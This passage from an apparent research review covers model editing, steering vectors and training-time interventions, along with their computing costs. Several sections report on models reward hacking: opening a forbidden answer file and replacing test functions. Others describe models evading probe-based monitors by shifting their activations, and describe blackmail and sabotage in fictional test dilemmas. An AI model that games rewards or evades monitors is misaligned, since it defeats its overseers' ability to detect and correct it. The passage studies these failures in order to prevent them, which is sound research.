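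Newer editors keep working through many more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that several of them share a normalization step, and that removing it makes them collapse immediately. *HiEdit* (2026), which selects different layers for different facts, still produced correct answers after 20,000 edits in the examples it gives. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), editing 10,000 facts together still worked, while leading sequential methods failed at that number. This suggests that the number of facts was less of a problem than adding them one by one. The paper therefore introduces a sequential method that, after each edit, gives exactly the same model as one combined edit would.

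### Fine-tuning as people normally do it

The same mistake explains much of fine-tuning's poor reputation for editing facts. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that earlier comparisons had trained a model on each fact until it was memorized, without returning to it later. Switching to ordinary training, which goes through the whole set several times, was enough on its own to raise one fine-tuning method's success from 75.3% to 99.7% with 1,000 facts on Llama 3 8B. It raised the success of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, from 3.8% to 90.5%. Training on small batches instead of single facts then reduced the damage to general abilities.

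Yang, Tang and colleagues also tried training 160 different parts of Llama 3 8B, and nearly all gave almost perfect success on the edited questions. This is further evidence that a fact doesn't have one proper location, although the choice of part affected success on paraphrased questions and the model's general abilities. Their final method, LocFT-BF, trains a single well-chosen part of the network. The table compares it with specialised editors after 3,000 edits to the same model, which wrote its answers freely. ZsRE is a set of factual questions, and RLEdit trains a second network to predict weight changes.

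| Method | ZsRE, edit takes | ZsRE, paraphrase | CounterFact, edit takes | CounterFact, paraphrase | General ability after ZsRE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 57.4 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.0 |

The unedited model scored 57.3 on general ability, so fine-tuning left that ability almost intact. The method also scaled to 100,000 facts in a 72-billion-parameter model, where it succeeded on 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the reworded ones. General ability fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

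This kind of fine-tuning does worst on paraphrased questions, especially in CounterFact, which puts irrelevant text in front of the question. On Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning passed only 11.8% of these tests, while MEMIT passed 40.9%. Yang, Tang and colleagues report that fine-tuning overtook MEMIT and AlphaEdit when similar irrelevant text was added to the training examples. More seriously, the main comparison omits the test on similar subjects, which fine-tuning failed in the original ROME experiments. A general ability score wouldn't show whether an edit that places one Seattle landmark in Paris also changed the model's answers about other Seattle landmarks. Fine-tuning this way also requires keeping a list of every edit and retraining on it when new facts arrive.

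The earlier *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) also found that slightly modified fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors when changing many facts together. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that specialised editors did better than fine-tuning on paraphrases, but it limited how much fine-tuning could change the weights, and fine-tuning with such limits had also generalized poorly in the ROME experiments.

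### Facts supplied in the prompt

An operator can avoid training by placing the new fact before the user's question. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) points out that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a large collection of facts requires retrieval. A search finds the stored facts most relevant to the question and adds only those to the prompt.

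Ren and colleagues found that a simple retrieval method, SCR, outperformed every weight-editing method they tested. They also applied many edits in sequence to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With SCR, the model then answered 90% of both the original and the reworded questions correctly. With AlphaEdit, it answered 46% of the original questions and 35% of the reworded ones correctly, and with ROME, 1% and 0%. Edited reasoning models also had a specific problem, in that they often brought up the old fact while thinking and undid the edit. The study didn't include LocFT-BF, so it doesn't show whether retrieval would also beat well-run fine-tuning.

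In Thede and colleagues' experiments, retrieval answered the updated questions almost perfectly, but its store contained those exact questions with their answers. On reworded questions, which are a better test, it averaged 78.6%. LoRA came second when the researchers blended each round of training with the previous ones, beating the specialised editors without slowing down answers. Retrieval took up to twice as long per answer.

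Retrieval hardly helped with questions that required combining two updated facts. Suppose the store contains the facts that podcasts take their name from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A user asks which company makes the product that gave podcasts their name. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search is likely to miss the second fact. Thede and colleagues' system found both facts for only about 10% of such questions, and even then the models had trouble combining them.

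Training can target these consequences directly. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes teaching a model new facts through stories and questions that take several steps to answer. Over five successive batches of edits, the model forgot only a little of the earlier material, and its MMLU score didn't fall.

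## Training experiments: using internal directions to guide fine-tuning

Fine-tuning teaches a model whatever makes the training examples more probable, including unintended behavior. For example, a model trained on reckless advice written in good French can learn recklessness along with the French. Researchers have tried to control this by adding or removing a direction in the model's activations during training, or by including a probe's reading in the reward. The finished model then runs without steering. These methods have worked on some faults that were hard to remove by changing the data, but a reward based on a probe can also teach a model to evade the probe.

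### Adding the unwanted trait during training

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, difference-in-means vectors for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method produces a vector automatically from only a plain-language description of the trait. The obvious use is to subtract the vector from a model that has picked up a bad trait in fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards.

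Adding a sycophancy vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning to be sycophantic. Suppose one coordinate of the activation represents the trait. It is 0 in the original model, and the training examples fit best when it is 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 3. If the operator adds 3 throughout training, the examples already fit, so training does not push the weights to change this coordinate, and it returns to 0 once the operator removes the vector. If the operator added only 2, training would change the weights to produce the remaining 1. Adding 5 would make them produce −2, and the model would end up with less of the trait than it had at first.

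Subtracting the vector after training leaves the trait in the weights, so the operator has to keep steering on every request and accept any side effects. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that steering with SAE features at run time doesn't stop training from producing a misaligned model. With preventative steering, however, the operator must know which trait to prevent, and choose a strength, before training starts.

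*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) tested preventative steering in nine setups, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training data in each setup showed one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one setup, the answers were written in French and recommended extreme sports irresponsibly. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. Without a wanted trait in the data, a method that prevented all learning would look perfect.

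They compared preventative steering with three existing methods:

- inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training and drops the request afterwards
- concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a direction during training
- KL regularization, which penalises the model for changing its answers to unrelated requests

On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, though results varied a lot between setups. In three setups, a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait because the model refused, didn't follow instructions reliably or lacked the ability. Inoculation prompting did badly in these setups, while preventative steering worked in two of the three.

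Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the vector with a LoRA adapter. They first train an adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then attach it, frozen, while a second adapter learns the task, and then remove the first. Versions of this method suppressed the unwanted trait more than preventative steering did while keeping about as much of the wanted one, although the uncertainty was too large to say how much better they were. An adapter of random numbers had no such effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait had much less, so the effect depended on what the adapter had learned. The benefit comes from supplying the trait during training, which can be done with an interpretable direction or with an adapter whose weights nobody has interpreted.

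### Screening the training data

An operator can also score training examples with a vector for an unwanted trait and remove the highest-scoring ones. This works only if the trait is visible in individual examples.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines an increase in OLMo 3's sycophancy during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. The researchers measured sycophancy by asking multiple-choice questions, telling the model its answer was wrong, and counting how often it changed its answer. The training data contained little obvious sycophancy: a second language model found it in less than 1% of the examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the chosen ones. Removing the 30,000 pairs that scored highest on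 a sycophancy vector reduced the model's sycophancy only slightly. The words that most activated this vector looked much like those that most activated a random one.

A likely explanation is how the pairs were made. Most chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B and most rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is over ten times as sycophantic, so training towards its answers and away from the smaller model's may increase sycophancy even when no single answer shows the difference.

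Screening has worked better for other traits. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compared the SAE features active in chosen and rejected answers in Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3, and used the differences to predict what DPO would teach Llama 3.1 8B. Predictions for groups of features explained about 90% of the variation in how the model's own answers changed, but the figure fell to 58% for predictions about particular kinds of prompt. The analysis also found groups of examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and safety tests confirmed that the model became less safe during DPO. This kind of screening can show what to test for after training, even if the operator removes no examples.

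### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes the unwanted concept from the activations instead of adding it. The researcher first finds one or more directions that represent the concept. At every training step, the method removes them from the activation:

h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − (h · u₂)u₂ − …

The directions u have length one and are at right angles to each other. Later layers receive h′, so they can't use what the subtraction removed to fit the examples. Gradients pass through the same subtraction, so earlier layers get no signal to write along those directions. The operator stops subtracting after training.

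In Riché and colleagues' tests, CAFT did worse on average than preventative steering. Fel and colleagues' theory suggests one reason, which is that training can rebuild the deleted concept in another direction. Take a model with two coordinates, where the first represents a useful feature and the second an unwanted one, and an output that adds the two together. Deleting the second coordinate leaves an error that still depends on the unwanted feature, and the quickest way to reduce this error is to write the feature into the first coordinate, which the output can still read. In a linear model, the first training step adds

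learning rate × β × (remaining output weight)

where β is the weight the unwanted feature would have in the best prediction. If these are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the first step already puts 0.05 of the unwanted feature into the first coordinate. The more useful the feature is for the task, the faster it comes back.

Fel and colleagues saw something similar when they trained DINOv2, an image model, to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photos, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so choosing among the photos could not have taught the model which cue to use. When the researchers penalised the model for relying on the direction that represented the background, the model's representation of the background moved to a new direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps, rather than less often, raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from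 about 85% to 95%.

The background could also survive in a form that linear probes can't read. Suppose a coordinate is −1 or 1 equally often when the background is water, and always 0 when it is land. Both average to 0, so the difference in means is zero, but the next layer can separate them by computing the absolute value. Fel and colleagues used LEACE, a more thorough linear method, to remove information about the background from a middle layer. A newly trained linear probe could then hardly detect the background, but a nonlinear probe still detected it almost perfectly, and two layers later linear probes could too. These experiments were on images, but CAFT also removes concepts linearly, so it could fail in the same way.

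### Penalising reliance on a concept

A model may need to represent a concept that it shouldn't act on. A model that judges answers, for instance, might need to recognise flattery in order to avoid preferring it. Fel and colleagues therefore tried penalising the use of sycophancy in OLMo 3 instead of its presence. The penalty they added to DPO was

λ × average of [(g · v)(h · v)]²

Here h is the activation, v is the sycophancy vector and g is the gradient of the preference, which measures how much the model's preference for the chosen answer would change if the activation moved slightly in each direction. If the activation extends 2 units along v and each unit strengthens the preference by 0.3, the product is 0.6 and its square is 0.36. The penalty is zero if the concept is absent or has no effect on the preference.

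At the right strength, this version of OLMo 3 7B learned nearly everything that DPO normally teaches without becoming more sycophantic. The method also worked on a 13-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model. Preventative steering with the same vector helped, but less. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by teaching the model less of everything.

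Bhalla and colleagues got a different ranking for other traits. When DPO had weakened refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, subtracting a concept score from the reward was the only method that restored those refusals fairly consistently without also increasing refusals of harmless requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering the chosen answers to strengthen refusals worked poorly, and the refusal vector then had less effect on the model, as if training had adapted to cancel it. Steering the rejected answers worked better.

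These methods are less precise than the idea of a direction for each concept suggests. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop DPO from teaching one kind of formatting, such as bold text or emoji, the other kinds usually became rarer too. SAE features caused fewer side effects but also changed the target behaviour less. Behaviours tied to particular prompts were even harder to prevent. The researchers targeted four, including flattering users who had speculative physics theories, but only one, inventing web links on sensitive subjects, fell by a statistically significant amount.

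### A probe's reading as the reward

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer a model tries. A program can check arithmetic, but checking the facts in a long biography takes a person or a capable model with web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to do this checking instead. They wanted Gemma 3 12B to make up fewer facts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, first found the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them on the web. These labels were used to train one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false. Whenever the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward for reinforcement learning was these scores multiplied by ratings for readability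 and relevance.

The full system made up 58% fewer facts than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Retractions and corrections contributed 13 points by fixing the claims they addressed, and inserting them into the answer contributed another 35 by making the rest of it more accurate. For each correction, the system also sampled 32 candidates and kept the best. When the probes flagged the original model's claims and its corrections were inserted into the text, its reduction was comparable to the 31% that the trained model achieved without insertion. Much of the 58% therefore depends on running the probes while the model is in use, and is not evidence that training with a probe's reward removed the tendency to make things up.

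### The forbidden answer file

The more direct test of probe rewards is in Fel and colleagues' paper, which Goodfire published on 5 November 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target but not the target itself. A file named target.txt contained it, and the prompt told the model not to open that file. A correct answer earned

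reward = 0.8 + 0.2 / (number of attempts)

so solving the puzzle at the first attempt earned 1 and at the second 0.9, whether or not the model had opened the file.

The penalty required a direction in layer 19 that represented cheating. The researchers obtained one direction from a probe trained on the original model's activations as it made permitted and forbidden tool requests. They obtained another from the difference between the mean activations for correct and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. They took the highest reading in each run of the puzzle, compared it with the readings in 31 other runs, and subtracted up to 0.4 from the reward for every standard deviation above the average. A run that scored 1 for its answer but had a reading two standard deviations above average could end up with a reward of 0.2.

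With ordinary training, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalizing a random direction made no difference. Every version that used a meaningful direction almost eliminated the cheating, and by the end the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles without opening the file. Discarding the runs in which the model had opened the file, without using a probe, worked in only one of three attempts.

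The effect carried over to chess puzzles that came with a similar forbidden file, although the model had no training on them.

| Training on the number puzzle | Opened the chess file | Solved without opening it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a frozen model's activations | at most 0.4% | 71% |

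The number puzzle had an easy legitimate solution, because the target was always the lowest number in the stated range. A model that noticed this could earn full marks without the file, so it lost very little by not cheating. A few lines of code could also have detected whenever the model opened the file, but the baselines didn't include a simple penalty for opening it. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes another task in which the cheating was obvious from the output, and a near-perfect probe added almost nothing to checking the text. The puzzle is still a good test of whether a reward based on a probe can change behaviour, but probes would be most valuable for cheating that no program can detect.

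Booth writes in a TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026), that the models Goodfire tested are about 1/300th the size of the largest current systems. Fel expects the method to work better on larger models because they represent concepts more cleanly. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the method "could be a breakthrough", but that its usefulness depends partly on whether the gains justify the work of finding and interpreting the right patterns.

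### Satisfying the probe instead of dropping the behaviour

A probe measures a behaviour imperfectly, and training tends to exploit imperfect measures. The model might learn to cheat in ways the probe never detected, or its activations might change so that the same cheating no longer triggers the probe. Training would then fail to remove the behaviour and also ruin a tool for detecting it. Booth reports that some researchers consider training on internal signals taboo for this reason.

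The risk depends partly on how training uses the probe's score. If the score is only a reward, training makes a piece of text more or less probable but doesn't directly target the activations that the text produces. If training also backpropagates through the probe, it adjusts the weights to lower the score on the same text, which can be easier than changing the behaviour.

Fel and colleagues tested this by giving the trained puzzle models a fixed set of old runs and checking whether the original probe could still recognise forbidden requests. When training backpropagated through the probe, its accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance, even though the model had stopped opening the file. With the other versions, it fell only to 87–90%. A new linear probe reached 97–98% in every case, so the information was still in the activations.

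They repeated the comparison with harmful requests. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and the last column is the probability that the original probe ranks a harmful answer above a safe one.

| Method | Harm | Harmless requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| DPO with a judge's preferences | 0.25 | 91% | 0.86 |
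| Training backwards through a probe | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy of the model | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

Training can't directly change the frozen copy's activations to fool the probe, but it can change the answers that the copy reads. The model refused many more harmless requests, and with longer training its answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which also get low harm scores. Ordinary preference training reduced harm less but caused neither problem. Fel and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

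Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide the strongest evidence for the objection in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests, and repeated every experiment ten times. When they penalized the model each time a probe detected cheating, most runs still ended with the model cheating. A penalty from a language model that read the answers also failed in most runs.

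Wong and colleagues compared the probe's readings of the same text in the original and the trained model to see how the model got past the probe. At first the model exploited mistakes the probe had always made. Later, once cheating was already common, the model's activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's readings. This happened even though training used the probe's score only as a reward, so limiting the score to that role doesn't guarantee that the probe will keep working.

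The probe's accuracy before training mattered less than whether its mistakes followed a pattern. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the correct verdict except on a random 10% or 30% of answers. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't exploit random mistakes. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs of the same task. It suppressed cheating far better, but the model's activations still shifted away from it in new runs.

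The penalty may have worked for Fel and colleagues because their model could easily earn full marks without cheating, whereas the programming problems were of medium or high difficulty. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems reduced cheating. Another possible reason is that opening a named file is a single, distinct act, with fewer variations for a probe to miss. Fel and colleagues' main puzzle results come from three runs per method, too few to rule out occasional failures.

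Wong and colleagues applied their findings to two other tasks, in which the model could earn reward by agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses or by inventing biographical facts. Some of the improved monitors returned these behaviours to their level before training. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed cheating more, but also gave the model more opportunity to learn what the monitor missed.

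Penalties can also fall on good solutions. *hacktrace* (2026) applied a probe penalty to programming tasks with conflicting tests. Early in training, the probe scored 2.6% of honest, passing solutions at 0.5 or higher.

### Choosing better training data

These methods are worth using only if they work better than simpler changes to ordinary training, the simplest of which is to stop sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved copies of several models as they learned to write insecure code, a standard way to produce emergent misalignment. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before they showed a statistically significant loss of alignment. A smaller loss could have begun earlier without being detected. Stopping early also doesn't help if the task itself rewards the unwanted behaviour.

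The best case for better data comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

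Example answers that discussed the values at stake, as well as ending in the right action, had a much larger effect, reducing the rate to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of such examples, it fell to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice. Claude never had to act in these, so they were quite unlike the test. Training on 3 million tokens of them matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the test. The result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had revised each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should think and behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

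In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

No experiment has compared this approach with preventative steering, CAFT or a probe's reward on the same problem. Its practical advantages are that it doesn't require finding a direction for the fault and gives the model no probe to get around. But it requires writing examples of the desired behavior, which doesn't help much when an unwanted trait comes from an existing dataset that looks harmless, as in OLMo 3. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating, which is the problem probe rewards are meant to solve.

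## Measured costs: data, computing, storage and access

A simple steering vector takes almost no resources to make, store or add. Operators need more resources to find a strength that works, run software that can change activations, host a model that gives access to them, and repeat much of this work when a new model replaces the old one.

### Examples and training

Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each synthetic example in AxBench, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent. Examples for 500 concepts would cost less than $5.

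Both methods also need little computing. A difference in means requires running each of the 144 examples through the model once. In SteerScope, the benchmark of side effects, LoRA training on the 9B model went through the 72 examples with the concept 24 times. That is 1,728 forward passes, each followed by a backward pass to calculate how to change the weights. If each example has 200 tokens, the total is about 350,000 tokens, which a modern GPU can process in minutes.

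The number of examples matters more when people have to write them, for instance to capture a company's tone. Yang and colleagues trained each method with 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept and compared the gain in AxBench score with the gain from all 144. Difference in means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their gain with only a few examples, while LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the prompt-imitating modules needed more. HyperSteer has an advantage because it starts from a pretrained network and trains on all the concepts together, so it can learn about one concept from examples of the others.

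However, a large share of a small effect can still be small. The table shows how much each method raised Gemma 2 9B's AxBench score.

| Method | 24 examples | 144 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Prompt-imitating modules, all layers | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| RePS vector | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| LoRA | 0.09 | 0.69 |

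The two columns come from separate tests with different requests. Prompting uses no training examples, so the 0.03 gap between its two figures roughly indicates how much the tests differ. The prompt-imitating modules gained more than twice as much with 24 examples as difference in means did with 144, although the modules needed more data to reach their best result. The very low score for LoRA with 24 examples may be specific to this model, since LoRA gained 0.39 on the 2B model.

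Results from small training sets also depend on which examples they contain. Yang and colleagues trained on five different sets of 24 examples. On the 2B model, the gain from difference in means averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between sets, so for many concepts the choice of examples probably determined whether the vector helped. The gain from the modules varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.12, but it averaged 0.63.

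### Training and labelling an SAE

SAEs take far more computing and storage to produce. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the SAEs that AxBench later used. They trained more than 400 for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. This took over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of stored activations.

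Steering needs only one of these SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features. At that speed, processing the usual 8 billion activations takes about 24 hours. The model first has to process all the text to produce these activations, and storing them takes 110 terabytes of disk space for a single layer of the 9B model.

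A smaller group can avoid storing activations by computing them during training and then discarding them. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that this makes it possible to train SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single A100 GPU. But the model must process the text again for every SAE of a different size. Lieberum and colleagues, who trained many SAEs on the same activations, calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

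The features then need labels. At AxBench's price per example, one call to a language model for each of 131,000 features would cost about $8. The real price is higher, because the model has to read several texts to label each feature, while AxBench's calls only had to include a request and a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features with forum tags instead of a language model. For most forums, their experiment took less than 24 hours on one machine with H100 GPUs. This included testing the labels by steering, but produced only 50 labelled features per layer for each forum.

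Anyone who steers Gemma 2 can download all of this for free, so the costs fall on operators whose model has no published SAEs. These costs have also limited the research. Wu and colleagues say they preferred models with existing SAEs to avoid the cost of training new ones.

### Searching for a strength

Choosing a steering strength can take more calls to a language model than writing the training examples. For each concept, AxBench used 70 answers and 210 ratings to search over 14 strengths, while GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 of the training examples. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 answers for each feature by running 20 requests at each of 20 strengths.

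Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, show why a search for the right steering strength is necessary. They generated 1.4 million steered answers with three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 requests and up to 45 strengths. A language model classified each answer as steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly. Averaged over all strengths, the difference-in-means method succeeded in only 16–22% of cases. Some concepts could be steered successfully over a wide range of strengths, while for others a small increase in strength moved answers from too weakly steered to too strongly steered.

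Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first six tokens of an answer. The classifier compares the steered activations with the model's unsteered activations for the same tokens. The search tries up to 20 strengths, starting with the most promising, and stops at the first success. With difference-in-means steering, the search succeeded about 98% as often as trying every strength and generated about 11% as many tokens.

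Much of that saving comes from stopping early. Just increasing the strength until an answer succeeds uses a little over a quarter of the tokens of the full search. Both shortcuts choose a new strength for every request and rely on a judge to recognise success. This is useful in research, but a product that had to generate and judge several answers before showing one would lose any saving over a prompt.

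Training a method that works at one strength for every concept also avoids the search. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this with FLAS, a network that takes a description of the concept and moves each activation in three steps, recalculating the direction at each step. Trained on 16,000 concepts, FLAS scored higher than prompting on AxBench even for concepts it wasn't trained on, though only by 0.02 on the 9B model.

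This shifts the work from the search to the training. On the 2B model, FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to outperform prompting, and when Yang and colleagues trained it on 500, it did worse than prompting. FLAS's network for the 9B model has 255 million parameters, and running it three times per token increases the arithmetic by up to about 8%. HyperSteer's network has over 26 times as many parameters as FLAS's.

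### A worked example: Gemma 2 9B

Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, according to Google's published configuration. Each layer has 16 query heads, which share 8 key heads and 8 value heads, and each head works with 256 numbers. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 9.2 billion parameters performs about 18.5 billion operations per token. A 400-token question with a 500-token answer therefore takes about 17 trillion operations.

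A 100-token instruction adds 100 tokens for the model to process, which is 1.85 trillion operations, or 11% more. Prompt caching avoids most of this. The serving software stores the keys and values for the instruction and reuses them whenever a request begins with the same text. Every later token still has to attend to the instruction, which takes

4 × 16 heads × 256 numbers × 100 tokens × 42 layers ≈ 69 million operations

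per token, or about 0.4% more. The 4 covers a multiplication and an addition to compare the query with each key, and the same again to sum the values. The stored keys and values take up 34 megabytes at two bytes per number.

Adding one vector in one layer takes 3,584 additions per token and 7 kilobytes of memory. For LoRA, suppose the adapter has rank 8 and changes the attention output matrix in every layer, which is 4,096 by 3,584. It then has

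8 × (4,096 + 3,584) × 42 ≈ 2.6 million numbers

which take up 5.2 megabytes and add about 5.2 million operations per token.

| Method | Extra arithmetic per request | GPU memory | Disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, no caching | 11% | 34 MB per conversation | under 1 KB of text |
| Instruction, cached | 0.4% | 34 MB, shared between conversations | under 1 KB of text |
| One added vector | 0.00002% | 7 KB | 7 KB |
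| LoRA adapter | 0.03% | 5.2 MB | 5.2 MB |
| Full fine-tuning | none | 18.5 GB | 18.5 GB |

An operator can also merge a LoRA adapter into the weights, which removes the extra arithmetic. But then each behaviour needs its own copy of the model, as with full fine-tuning.

The vector uses about 19,000 times less arithmetic than the cached instruction, but this saves only 0.4% of the total arithmetic. Zhengxuan Wu therefore argues in *On representation steering* that researchers should not assume steering along one direction is the efficient choice. An instruction takes up a smaller share of the total arithmetic as conversations get longer, while vectors and adapters require extra engineering work and files to manage. Wu thinks a better argument for steering is its resistance to attacks that override instructions.

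Wu's percentages are not reliable. For a 50-token instruction in a 16,384-token conversation, the extra arithmetic is 0.0001% in the text, 0.008% in the table and about 0.014% when calculated from the formula. The formula also counts only one attention head per layer. Counting all the heads, as in the Gemma example, gives a higher figure but doesn't change the conclusion.

The comparison changes with long prompts or many different controls. A 2,000-token prompt full of examples would add about 7% to the arithmetic even with caching, and its cache would take up 690 megabytes. If 10,000 users each had their own control, the vectors would fit in 72 megabytes, while the adapters would need 52 gigabytes and the cached instructions 344 gigabytes. The operator could instead store the instructions as text and process them again for each request, but this would add the 11% to the arithmetic.

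### Measured speed

In practice, steering slows a model down more than you would expect from the arithmetic. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) added steering to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and timed it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one A6000 GPU. The tests used all-zero vectors so that steering would not change the length of the answers. The table shows how much slower the model generated text, for short answers of up to 128 tokens and long ones of up to 2,048.

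| Steering | One request, short | One request, long | Many requests, short | Many requests, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 11% | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| All 28 layers | 21% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| Three vectors in all layers | 34% | 23% | 19% | 9% |

Adding a vector in one layer takes far too little arithmetic to explain a slowdown of 4–14%, so the delay probably comes from extra software steps. If those steps take about the same time on any model, the percentage would be smaller for a larger model, which spends longer on each token. The experiment didn't time a prompt, but if a cached 100-token instruction slows a model by well under 1%, as the arithmetic suggests, a steering vector could easily slow it more.

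The choice of software affects speed much more than the number of vectors does. With many long requests and steering in all layers, EasySteer generated 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng, two older steering tools. Much of this gap probably comes from EasySteer's use of vLLM, since the older tools run on Transformers, a library that isn't built for fast serving.

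Xu, Mei and colleagues did not report speeds for a service where every user has a different vector. The software would have to look up the right vector for each request in a batch. This should take little arithmetic, but the delay could still be larger than with one shared vector.

Steering with an SAE can be slower still. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) timed it on four diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text in repeated steps instead of adding one token at a time. Adding a vector barely changed the running time, while SAE steering increased it by 5–51%. Some of this extra time may be avoidable. Running a full SAE with 131,000 features would add about 10% to Gemma 2 9B's arithmetic, but clamping one feature requires only that feature's score and direction. This shortcut doesn't work for SAEs that keep only the highest-scoring features on each token, because they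 must compute every score first.

### Access to activations

Many operators can't use methods that need access to a model's activations, however fast those methods are. Commercial interfaces accept prompts, and some providers sell fine-tuning, but most don't give customers access to activations. HyperSteer, FLAS and the prompt-imitating modules also need that access, even though their users specify the behaviour in words.

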